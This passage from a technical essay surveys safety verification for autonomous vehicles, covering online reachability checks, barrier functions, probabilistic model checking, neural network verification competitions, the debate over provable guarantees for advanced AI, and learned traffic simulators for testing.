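A proof can cover a shorter period if the verification runs in the car as it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones together. Their framework checks each planned movement just before the car makes it.

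The check has to include a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. At every planning step, the program adds this manoeuvre to the intended movement and tests the whole sequence against the reachable sets of the surrounding traffic. If the sequence passes, the car drives the first part of it and plans again. If not, the planner tries something else, and in the worst case the car carries out the already verified fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous step. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre will therefore always have one, by the same kind of induction as in the car-following proof.

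The fail-safe manoeuvre determines how far ahead the program must predict. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the predicted sets grow larger and the program rejects more plans. The compromise was to brake at 4 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s then takes 7.5 seconds, compared with 5 seconds at 6 m/s².

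Althoff and Dolan had tested online verification on a real automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. But according to Pek, existing methods were not ready for general use. They were too slow for planners that revise their plans 20 times a second, they could not guarantee safety beyond a fixed period, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) addressed these problems with a safety layer that fits on top of any planner. The layer was designed for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. In critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car made only safe movements, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. This is good evidence that the layer does not depend on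 the planner, but weaker evidence about the assumption that other road users obey the rules, because the recorded drivers could not react to the new car and real drivers do break traffic rules.

The same research group has since applied the layer to a language model. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) gives the model a written description of the traffic and asks it to rank possible actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". A program translates each action into a logical formula and computes which states the car can reach while carrying out the action without colliding.

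In one test, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed because the car's reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds, meaning every position it could have reached overlapped the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. The second choice also failed, but the third, to slow down and stay in the lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues also required the car to obey three German traffic rules, the third choice failed too, and the car braked to a standstill.

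The car has to treat an over-large set differently when the set is its own reachable set. The action is impossible if the enlarged set is empty, but a non-empty set may still have no drivable path through it, so a planner has to find one.

In 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the model's first three choices passed 99.8 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of safety against unexpected behaviour, because the check used the paths that other vehicles had taken. Lin and colleagues also left the traffic rules out of this test, since many of the recorded human drivers had broken them. In simulated driving, they used sets of possible behaviour that allowed other vehicles to accelerate at up to 12 m/s², but looked only 8 steps ahead instead of 15.

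*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes online reachability analysis on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The vehicle's surroundings are only partly known because currents push it around and its sonar updates slowly.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it unnecessary to compute where everything could go. The verifier looks for a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller must then choose its input $u$ so that at all times

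$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly $h$ is allowed to fall. On the edge $h$ must not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives the example of an object moving towards a wall. The wall is at 1 metre and the object should stay at or beyond 3 metres, so $h = x - 3$, where $x$ is the object's position in metres. The object's ordinary controller drives it towards a point behind the wall at $0.5x$ metres per second. A filter enforces the barrier condition, which limits the speed to $3(x-3)$ metres per second when $\gamma = 3$ per second. At 10 metres, the controller's speed is 5 m/s and the limit is 21 m/s, so the filter changes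 nothing. Below 3.6 metres, the limit is lower than the controller's speed, so the filter slows the object and keeps it from crossing the 3-metre line. In principle the ordinary controller could be a neural network, since the proof concerns only the filter's output.

For the two cars, leave the reaction time aside and let the leader brake at up to 8 m/s² and the follower at up to 6. With a gap $d$ and speeds $v_f$ in front and $v_r$ behind, a suitable function is

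$$h = d + \frac{v_f^2}{2\times 8} - \frac{v_r^2}{2\times 6}$$

This is the gap that would be left if both cars braked to a standstill at those rates. When the follower brakes fully, the speed terms for the follower cancel and

$$\dot h = v_f\left(1 + \frac{a_f}{8}\right)$$

where $a_f$ is the leader's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. As long as the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², this is never negative, so the follower can always stop $h$ from falling. If a leader travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 10 m/s², $h$ falls by 7.5 metres per second even though the follower is doing all it can.

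Finding $h$ is the difficult step. The gap alone would not work as $h$ for the cars, because braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar failure for a pendulum balanced upright. A function that limits the pendulum's angle and speed separately is not a barrier function, but adding a term that multiplies the two makes it one.

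Alan and colleagues then tested a barrier function on a full-size lorry without a trailer. The controller had kept the lorry safe in simulation, but on the test track it let the lorry get too close to the vehicle ahead when that vehicle braked hard, because the real brakes did not respond as they did in the model. The team measured the discrepancy and redesigned the controller using input-to-state safety. This theory is used to calculate how far the system can stray outside the safe set for a disturbance of a given size, and therefore how quickly the guarantee weakens when an assumption is slightly false. The new controller kept the required distance.

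Other traffic can also put a car outside the safe set through no fault of the controller, for example when another driver cuts in too close. The theorem does not apply then, because it assumes that the car starts inside the safe set. Moon and colleagues propose a condition with two boundaries, so that a system that has crossed the first still cannot cross the second, beyond which there is a collision.

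### Transition models

Reachable sets and barrier functions use limits, which treat a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² every day and one that does so once in ten years in the same way. A transition model, such as a Markov chain, adds frequencies: $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ in one step. The probability $p_k(s)$ of a failure within $k$ steps is 1 if $s$ is already a failure. Otherwise it is 0 for $k=0$, and for later steps

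$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s')$$

A program starts with $k=0$ and works upwards. Suppose that during steady driving the car ahead begins a hard stop with probability 0.00002 per second, and that a hard stop leads to a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise to steady driving again. The probability of a crash is then 0.0000002 within 2 seconds and about 0.00072 within an hour (3,600 steps), which is one crash in roughly 1,400 hours.

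PRISM, a program developed at the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, does such calculations for models with millions of situations. An engineer can use it to check whether the probability of a crash within 3,600 steps is below 0.001, and for this model it is.

Sometimes the verifier does not know a probability but can name the possibilities. The model can then leave the choice open, and the program assumes the worst option at each step:

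$$p_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, p_{k-1}(s')$$

Suppose a hard stop leads to a crash with probability 0.01 on a dry road and 0.05 on a wet one. If the model does not specify the weather, the calculated probability of a crash in an hour is about 0.0036. The claim that this probability is below 0.001 therefore fails, although it might well be true in a dry country.

The proof gives a failure probability that is correct for the model, apart from rounding. To apply it to the road, one must assume that the list of situations is complete, the probabilities are right and the Markov condition holds.

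When a model is too large for an exact calculation, verifiers can run it many times from a given starting situation and count the failures. This is called statistical model checking, and He and colleagues describe it for Petri nets, which are diagrams that link states to the events that change them. Verifiers then use standard statistical methods to bound the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. The method adds sampling error, but the assumptions are still those written in the diagram.

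### Models fitted to samples

In all these examples, somebody simply chose the numbers. They can also come from samples. Suppose engineers record $N$ independent stops by cars on the road and take as their limit the smallest $b$ that covers all of them:

$$\text{minimise } b \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \ge b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N$$

The engineers can set the limit $b$ at the hardest braking recorded in $N$ stops. This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which optimises a model subject to one constraint per sample and then bounds the probability that the result will violate a new sample's constraint. Here, the probability that the next stop is harder than $b$ is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This bound fails only if all $N$ recorded stops missed the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of stops, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If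 the hardest of 1,000 stops was 9 m/s², the engineers can be 99 per cent confident that this limit covers at least 99.5 per cent of stops. The safe gap in the two-car example is then 55 metres.

He and colleagues describe the same idea for more complicated objects. A theory called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC, concerns a hypothesis $H$ that every one of $N$ samples satisfies. For a large enough $N$,

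$$P\big(\text{the probability that a new sample violates } H \text{ is below } \varepsilon\big) > 1-\alpha$$

"Approximately" refers to the tolerated violation rate $\varepsilon$, and "probably" to the chance $\alpha$ that the samples were misleading. In a PAC barrier function, $H$ is the statement that the barrier conditions hold. If the verifier fits the function to the same samples, the bound must account for the fitting, and a function with more adjustable parameters needs more samples. If some samples violate the barrier conditions, the verifier loosens the conditions until the problem has a solution, which also weakens the guarantee.

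He and colleagues rightly class these methods as explicit, even though they use sampling, because the samples produce something that people can read and a proof can use, such as the limit of 9 m/s². The form of the model is also a stated assumption, for example that a single limit on braking is enough to describe the leader. A tester who only counts crashes in sampled scenarios gets a failure rate but no such model. However, it remains an implicit assumption that the recorded stops are typical of those the car will meet.

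PAC invariant sets need particular care with time. An invariant set in the strict sense is one that the system never leaves, like the safe set of a barrier function. In the PAC version, a set $\Phi$ that contains no failures only has to satisfy

$$P(\sigma_{t+1} \in \Phi \mid \sigma_t \in \Phi) > 1-\alpha$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is now the probability of leaving in one step. An $\alpha$ of 0.0001 sounds small. If the bound holds at every step, whatever happened before, the probability of staying inside for 1,000 steps is at least $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$, so the guarantee allows the system to leave with a probability of about 9.5 per cent. With ten steps per second, that is less than two minutes of driving. Over an hour, the permitted probability rises to about 97 per cent, and the guarantee is worth almost nothing. To keep the total for 1,000 steps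 at 0.0001, the verifier would have to prove a bound of about one in ten million per step.

Even that calculation can be too optimistic. If the samples show only that the system leaves $\Phi$ with probability 0.0001 on average across $\Phi$, the probability may be much higher near the edge, and a system that tends to drift towards the edge will leave more often than calculated. However, the true risk of a crash may be far below the 9.5 per cent that the proof allows because, as He and colleagues point out, the method treats every state outside $\Phi$ as unsafe, including many from which the system would recover.

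## Whether written assumptions scale to complex environments

The weak guarantee that a PAC invariant set gives over an hour of driving is one of two examples in a broader argument. He and colleagues think that intermediate models cannot cope with environments as complicated as city traffic. Their other example is the Petri net, because nobody can write down a probability for every change of state on a busy street. The argument runs as follows:

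1. A proof that uses an intermediate model needs explicit assumptions about the system and its environment.
2. When the environment has very many variables, nobody can make these assumptions accurate.
3. Inaccurate assumptions leave out some of the rare cases in which the system fails.
4. If engineers loosen the assumptions until they cover every such case, the proof gives a bound on the risk that is too high to be useful.

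If so, the approach would not scale, although He and colleagues agree that it has worked well on many small systems. They also admit that nobody can yet rely on their preferred alternative, sampling from learned models, because the general framework it needs does not exist.

Such proofs need explicit assumptions almost by definition. This is a weak objection to them, since sampling needs assumptions too. The rest of the argument depends on how wrong written assumptions are in practice and what it takes to make them safe.

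### A barrier function in freeway traffic

A group at Vanderbilt University has twice taken a barrier function out of the simulator and onto public roads. For the first trial, Gunter, Nice and colleagues, in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, drove a Toyota RAV4 around Nashville between December 2021 and January 2022, mostly on freeways. The car's ordinary controller was a deliberately unsafe cruise control. It held the speed that the driver had set and took no account of the vehicle ahead, so it would have driven into anything slower. A barrier function had to prevent this by keeping a gap of at least two seconds:

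$$h = s - 2v_f$$

Here $s$ is the gap in metres and $v_f$ the speed of the following car. If $v_l$ is the leader's speed and $u$ the follower's acceleration, $h$ changes at the rate $v_l - v_f - 2u$. The barrier condition, with $\gamma = 0.1$ per second, then becomes a limit on the acceleration:

$$u \le \frac{v_l - v_f}{2} + 0.05\,(s - 2v_f)$$

The car used the lower of this limit and the acceleration the cruise control chose. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind another travelling at 20 m/s, the limit is −2 m/s², so it has to brake.

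The proof assumes that the radar measures the gap correctly, that the car accelerates or brakes exactly as commanded, without delay, and that it can brake as hard as the formula requires. The last assumption is easy to overlook because the leader's braking does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee seems to hold however hard the leader brakes. For example, a follower travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, still has its two-second gap, but the formula requires it to brake at 15 m/s², which is harder than ordinary road cars can brake.

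Gunter and colleagues recorded 1.9 hours with the barrier function in control. Other drivers cut in too close 55 times, or about once every two minutes. The theorem does not cover these cases, but the controller restored the gap every time. The gap also fell below two seconds when nobody had cut in, which the proof had ruled out. It fell as low as 1.17 seconds, and the largest shortfall was 8.7 metres. The likely causes were errors and delays in the sensors and in the car's response to commands, and disturbances such as hills.

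*Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2025) describes the later trial, which covered 1.17 hours of congested freeway traffic. When the car started with a safe gap, the gap later fell at most 3.4 metres short of the safe distance, and less than 2 metres short in 90 per cent of violations. When a merging vehicle had left the gap more than 5 metres short, the car was moving back towards a safe gap more than 98 per cent of the time. It never came closer than 11.7 metres to the vehicle in front. The team suspects that the car braked less than the barrier function required.

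These trials support the claim that written assumptions are inaccurate, even for car following, which is about the simplest thing a car does in traffic. However, the suspected errors were largely in the model of the car, which engineers can measure and correct, as Alan and colleagues did with their lorry. In the first trial, the violations were also small compared with those the cruise control would have caused without the barrier function. If a false assumption reduces the gap between vehicles by a few metres, engineers can add those metres to the required following distance.

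A controller can stay within its safety constraints even when its model of another driver is wrong. In a simulated emergency lane change in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (2026), a neighbouring car drifted slightly sideways, which the controller's model had not predicted, but the barrier values stayed at or above zero throughout the manoeuvre.

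None of this reveals much about rare cases. One or two hours on the road will expose a fault that occurs every few minutes, but He and colleagues are worried about the assumption that fails once in a million hours.

### What it costs to verify a neural network

Besides inaccurate assumptions, He and colleagues criticise the amount of computing that proofs need, especially for systems with large neural networks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, also lists "serious scalability challenges" as a weakness of formal verification.

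An annual competition gives some idea of the sizes involved. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. A typical property is that a network's classification of a picture stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a certain amount. These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

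| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 minutes |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Generating pictures of a vehicle ahead and judging its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | about 17 minutes |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes |

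The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, a design from 2014, though its inclusion does not mean that the tools could solve the problem. The transformers are better evidence of what the tools can handle. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, but the team that proposed this problem used only two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly.

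The properties are also narrow. For the transformers, each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts such artificial disturbances with those that matter in practice, such as rain, fog and people altering the scene.

Many of the tools themselves rely on an unstated assumption that networks calculate with exact numbers, whereas real computers round. The organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples for 2026, but they acknowledge that rounding can still determine the result in cases very close to the boundary.

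To prove that a car controlled by a neural network is safe, a verifier has to follow the network's decisions and the car's motion through many steps, rather than analyze the network alone. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 such problems. None of the problems had more than 12 state variables or a network with much more than 500 hidden neurons. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed while the car ahead slows down. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that the car keeps its distance for the next five seconds. However, the written assumption that the car ahead brakes at only about 2 m/s² makes the network's task easier.

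Other results were less encouraging. In a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew so fast that the proof failed. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded after the range of starting values was cut to 40 per cent of the original in each of four dimensions, which left $0.4^4$, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original starting states.

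The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. Sasaki and colleagues included two controllers of the same size for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, which had learned from whole sets of states instead of single points.

For many controllers, engineers can avoid the computation needed to verify the network. They can instead prove properties of a filter applied to its output, such as a barrier function or an online check of each manoeuvre. This does not work for perception, because the filter itself depends on measurements of where the other vehicles are. Computing demands therefore limit proofs most when the network supplies those measurements.

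### Variables that nobody has listed

Seshia and colleagues explain why formal methods worked well for device drivers, the programs a computer uses to control its hardware. A driver's interface with its environment is well defined, and verifiers can let the environment do anything within a few constraints, including things it would never do, and still complete the proof.

Perhaps nobody can name all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic. If verifiers model even the known variables permissively, they are likely to get many counterexamples that could not happen, such as every pedestrian on the pavement jumping into the road at once. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed modelling an unpredictable physical environment as an open challenge.

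This supports He and colleagues more strongly than the freeway trials do, because cautious assumptions about the listed variables do not protect against a variable missing from the list. For example, an engineer who assumes that the car ahead can brake very hard has not accounted for a ladder falling off its roof.

A broad enough bound can still cover causes that nobody thought of. If the proof assumes only that nothing on the road moves faster than a certain speed, it applies whether the object is a motorcyclist or a mattress. But the car then has to keep clear of a large area around everything it sees. Using a broad bound to cover a missing variable therefore brings back the conservatism in the fourth step of the argument.

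### Leaving some cases out

He and colleagues want to show that the residual risk is below a threshold. A proof can leave cases out and still support that conclusion, as long as somebody can bound how often those cases occur. Their goal therefore doesn't force engineers into the choice they describe, between assumptions that miss dangerous cases and assumptions so loose that the risk bound is useless.

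Suppose a proof shows that the system never fails while the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_m$ all hold. A failure then requires at least one of them to be false, so

$$\text{residual risk} \le P(A_1 \text{ is false}) + \dots + P(A_m \text{ is false})$$

If there are 1,000 assumptions and each is false in at most one scenario in a million, the risk is at most one in 1,000. This bound grows in proportion to the number of assumptions, much more slowly than the number of scenarios, which grows exponentially. But the bound may still be far too high. To lower it to one in a million, engineers would have to show that each assumption is false in at most one scenario in a billion.

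Such a bound can be estimated sooner than the crash rate, but it overstates the risk. Suppose one in 100 very hard stops leads to a crash. A fleet will then record about 100 very hard stops for every crash of this kind, so engineers can learn how often the assumption fails long before they could learn how often cars crash. But because only one in 100 of these stops leads to a crash, the bound is 100 times the true risk.

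The claim that covering everything is too conservative therefore holds only in a weaker form. How conservative the proof must be depends on how often the assumptions fail harmlessly, which varies by assumption. The missing variables are still the harder problem, because the sum leaves out any assumption that nobody knew they were making.

### Asking less of the environment

Verifiers usually start with a description of the environment and then check whether the system is safe in it. Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling, in which the verifier instead starts with the system and the safety property and looks for the weakest assumption about the environment under which the system has that property. The system must be able to check the assumption efficiently while it runs, and if there is a human operator, the operator should preferably be able to understand it. These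 extra requirements may force the verifier to accept a somewhat stronger assumption than necessary.

In the two-car example, a follower with a gap of 60 metres has to assume that the leader brakes at no more than 10 m/s², while one with a gap of 80 metres can allow up to 18 m/s². Neither limit requires a theory of why drivers brake. However, the method does not help if the weakest assumption concerns something that sensors cannot measure, such as the quality of the leader's brakes. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues cited preliminary results in simple cases and wrote that the idea needed more research before it would be practical.

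Another response is to learn a model from data and then state conditions on it. In the competition problem with images of a vehicle ahead, a trained network generates a camera image of at most 64 by 64 pixels from five numbers. One is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four represent everything else that affects the image. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that this estimate stays close to the true distance when the five numbers are within small stated ranges.

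This greatly simplifies the problem, because thousands of pixel values now depend on five numbers whose limits anyone can read. It also gives a statement about perception that a proof can use. But the proof covers only images that the first network can generate. Applying it to a real system requires the implicit assumption that the camera will never produce a different kind of image, which can't be checked from the ranges of the five numbers.

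Engineers can also prove parts of the problem separately. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses one barrier function for the speed limit and others for the distance to each of two vehicles in front, which it assumes will behave in the worst possible way. It then shows that the car can satisfy all the conditions together, an essential step because two rules that are each safe alone may require opposite actions. With a few vehicles and compatible rules, the work grows slowly as the engineer adds more.

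Farrell and colleagues describe a case with more varied components, a spacecraft that uses a camera and a robotic arm to catch space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for an existing system, including how it chooses a grasping point and how hard it grips. They checked some by proof and others with monitors while the system ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. The requirements had seemed to hold in simulation, but tests with physical hardware revealed limitations that the simulation had missed. Splitting up the proof made the work manageable but did not ensure that the models of the parts were correct.

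All these examples are small. To the knowledge of He and colleagues, nobody has proved a driverless car free of crashes on real roads. The safety layer that Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested on recorded city traffic probably comes closest. They got that far by claiming only that the car would cause no accident while others obeyed the traffic rules, which is much easier to prove than that no accident will happen. Written assumptions seem to scale best when engineers narrow the claim in this way.

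### Proofs about more powerful AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to apply the approach to AI systems far more capable than a driverless car. Their proposal set off a long online argument in 2024 and 2025, again mainly about the accuracy of written models.

One critic argued that physics, biology and social life have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for instance, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal errors, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

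The critic's main example was a machine that produces DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Predicting a new virus's exact effects would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Some participants replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary life, but nobody can calculate from those laws how ill a person will become.

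Defenders of the proposal answered that a model can be reliable without being exact. A proof can use a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees, provided the temperature does stay below 50. For the virus, one defender suggested examining whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. If none of them could, the virus cannot infect anyone. Another defender wanted a board of experts to draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, so that the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

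Both suggestions make the proof easier but leave a hard problem outside it. Safety depends on the experts' judgement if the list is used, and on a model that identifies every way into the cell if the protein test is used. The protein test could also miss sequences that do harm by some route other than infection. The defender accepted that it would reject some useful gene therapies as well. He and colleagues criticise this kind of conservatism, but it does less damage here than on a road, because a laboratory can survive a refused order while a car that won't enter traffic is useless.

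Both sides made substantial concessions. The defender recommended the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but did not think it suitable for chatbots, chaotic processes, or problems that depend on what particular people do. Some guarantees might last only a short time, after which the system would need a new proof or have to shut down. The critic agreed that formal verification would help make cars and drones safer, and did not object to models that give rough estimates of failure rates.

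The remaining disagreement is whether enough valuable tasks are narrow enough for the approach to work. A second critic, who liked formal methods in general, thought it absurd to expect conservative models to be both correct and useful, and asked for a demonstration. The defenders replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. That was a fair reason to wait for evidence at the time, but it did not show that such models could be built.

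### Cheaper proofs and accurate models

The defenders also expected AI to do much of the work, and it has begun to write the software that searches for proofs. A two-person team used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to write vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 neural network competition, in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, so a tool that often gave wrong answers could hardly have done so well. The scoring was less strict about false proofs, since a tool lost points for one only if another tool found a valid counterexample.

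Writing the models is separate work, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to reduce through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has funded work on a new modelling language meant to let people combine probabilities with statements that leave a value open, such as "the temperature is somewhere below 50 degrees". Supporters hope that AI assistants will draft parts of a model and look for surprising consequences that reveal mistakes, and that people will still be able to audit the finished model. So far, the evidence that AI has reduced the work involved is much better for verification tools than for models of the environment.

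Producing a model faster does not necessarily make it more accurate. An AI system may be able to write the equations for two cars in seconds and prove the formula for the safe gap, but the equations do not include the strength of the lead car's brakes. In the freeway trials, nobody found a mistake in the mathematics. The gap shrank because the real car did not behave like the one in the proof, and a faster proof would not have prevented that.

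AI could still improve accuracy indirectly. It might suggest conditions that the engineers had forgotten, as participants in the falling-ball exercise found conditions that others had missed. If AI let engineers rewrite a model and its proof in a day, they could also do so after every road test. They would then spend most of their time waiting for the tests, because a fleet has to drive until it encounters the hard stop that shows the limit is too low.

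## Learning an environment from data and testing in it

A fleet that waits for a hard stop also records everything else that happens around it. Engineers can reduce those recordings to a few limits for a proof, or they can fit a model to all of them and test the system inside that model. Testing in a learned environment has four steps:

1. Record how road users behave, with sensors on cars or at the roadside.
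2. Fit a model that takes the current traffic situation and returns a probability distribution over what each road user does next.
3. Place the system under test in the model. At every time step, draw an action for each of the other road users, let the system choose its own action, and move everyone accordingly.
4. Run many such scenarios and report the share that ended in failure.

Engineers could skip the second step and replay the recordings, but recorded cars do not react to the system being tested. If the system brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the test counts a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

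### Drawing scenarios without knowing their probabilities

The tester only has to sample scenarios, not calculate how likely each one is. In one minute of traffic, 30 vehicles that each choose an action every 0.4 seconds take 4,500 actions. A formula for the probability of a crash would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of actions that ends in one. The simulator instead samples the actions one after another, and the tester notes whether there was a crash.

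The number of vehicles does not affect the sampling error either. If the true failure rate is $r$, an estimate from $n$ independent scenarios has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 scenarios, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.1 percentage points, whether each scenario contains 3 vehicles or 300. Given a good model to sample from, sampling therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality, but rare failures still require many samples (the curse of rarity).

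The scenarios can even come from a source whose probabilities nobody can calculate, such as a video generator. But testers who speed up the test by making dangerous behaviour more common need those probabilities to correct the result.

Testing in a learned environment assumes that the model draws from the right distribution. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) give the example of one car circling a roundabout and another about to enter. If the simulated distances between such cars differ from the real ones, the simulator can produce too few crashes and make a driverless car look safer than it is.

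### A roundabout in Ann Arbor

For decades, traffic simulators used hand-written rules to control how surrounding vehicles followed others, changed lanes and accepted gaps. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) replaced these rules on a simulated highway with distributions taken from recorded driving. The paper also explained that, with this approach, a small error in one step changes the situation in the next, so the simulated traffic gradually drifts from real traffic.

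Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had logged each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The network takes the last two seconds of movement for up to 32 vehicles and produces a bell-shaped distribution for where each will go next. The simulator draws from these distributions, moves the vehicles and feeds the new positions back into the network. To limit drift, the researchers trained a second network to tell simulated paths from recorded ones, and trained the first to produce paths that the second would classify as recorded.

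The network reproduced ordinary driving well but caused far too many crashes. It had learned from recordings of almost entirely uneventful traffic, and a prediction error that is harmless on an empty road can cause a collision when two cars pass close together. To correct this, whenever the network predicts a collision in the next step, the simulator accepts it with a certain probability and otherwise changes the vehicles' movements to prevent it. A second network makes these changes, which it learned from a hand-written rule that makes vehicles repel each other when they are about to collide.

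The researchers found the acceptance probability by trial. They guessed a value $p$, ran the simulation, measured its crash rate $c$ and replaced $p$ with

$$p_{\text{new}} = p \times \frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c}$$

For example, if a value of 0.1 produces four times as many crashes as it should, the next value is 0.025. They then adjusted the probability for each type of crash. If rear-end collisions made up 20 per cent of simulated crashes but 30 per cent of real ones, their acceptance probability would rise by half.

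In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles crashed once per 8,000 km, compared with once per 8,260 km at the real roundabout. This match mainly shows that the calibration worked, since the researchers had adjusted the acceptance probability until the rates agreed. The same is true of the crash types, which they had fitted to police reports.

Yan and colleagues compared five other statistics from the simulation with real traffic: the vehicles' speeds, the distances between them, the distance and speed of the nearest circling car when an entering driver gave way, the severity of crashes, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The simulated distributions resembled the real ones. Crash severity is probably the most informative for safety, because they did not use it for calibration. But every vehicle in the simulation behaved like a human-driven car. They did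 not test a driverless car in it, and they warned that people might drive differently around one.

### Adding the errors that people make

By October 2026, Liu, who had worked on the roundabout model, and several of his co-authors had proposed a safety test that an independent body could apply to any driverless car without knowing how its software works. The test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), consists of a Behavioral Competency Test and a Driving Intelligence Test.

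The competency test resembles a driving test for people, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The researchers took the speeds and distances for this situation from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and selected 36 cases of varying difficulty. A driverless car must complete each case three times without a collision. The researchers assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they need this assumption to conclude from 36 cases that the car can handle cut-ins in general.

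In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic on a copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other vehicles' ordinary behaviour comes from recorded driving. The recordings contain too few crashes, so the researchers make the simulated drivers commit errors. The four error types come from a study of crash causes: recognition errors (41 per cent of crashes), decision errors (33 per cent), performance errors (11 per cent) and sleep-related errors (7 per cent). At every time step, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. A driver who ignores the car ahead may run into it, and one who ignores a car in the next lane may cut it off.

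The probabilities of these errors also need calibration. The simulated frequency of crash type $k$ is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

where $A_{k,i}$ is how much error $i$ contributes to that type of crash and $I_i$ is the factor by which the researchers scale the probability of the error. A program chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then run the simulation again and repeat the calculation.

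The formula assumes that the crash rate is proportional to the probability of the error. If ignoring the car ahead causes one rear-end crash per million miles in the simulator and the real figure is 1.5, the factor should be 1.5. This is reasonable when errors are rare and a single error is enough to cause the crash. It fails for crashes in which two drivers must make a mistake at the same moment, because doubling both probabilities makes such crashes four times as common. Liu and colleagues accept that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they limit the factors and repeat the calculation.

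The learned environment therefore also contains explicit assumptions, which people can dispute one by one. For instance, a driver who has fallen asleep ignores every other vehicle, so the assumption that drivers ignore one neighbour at a time probably describes sleep-related crashes poorly.

### A test of open-source driving software

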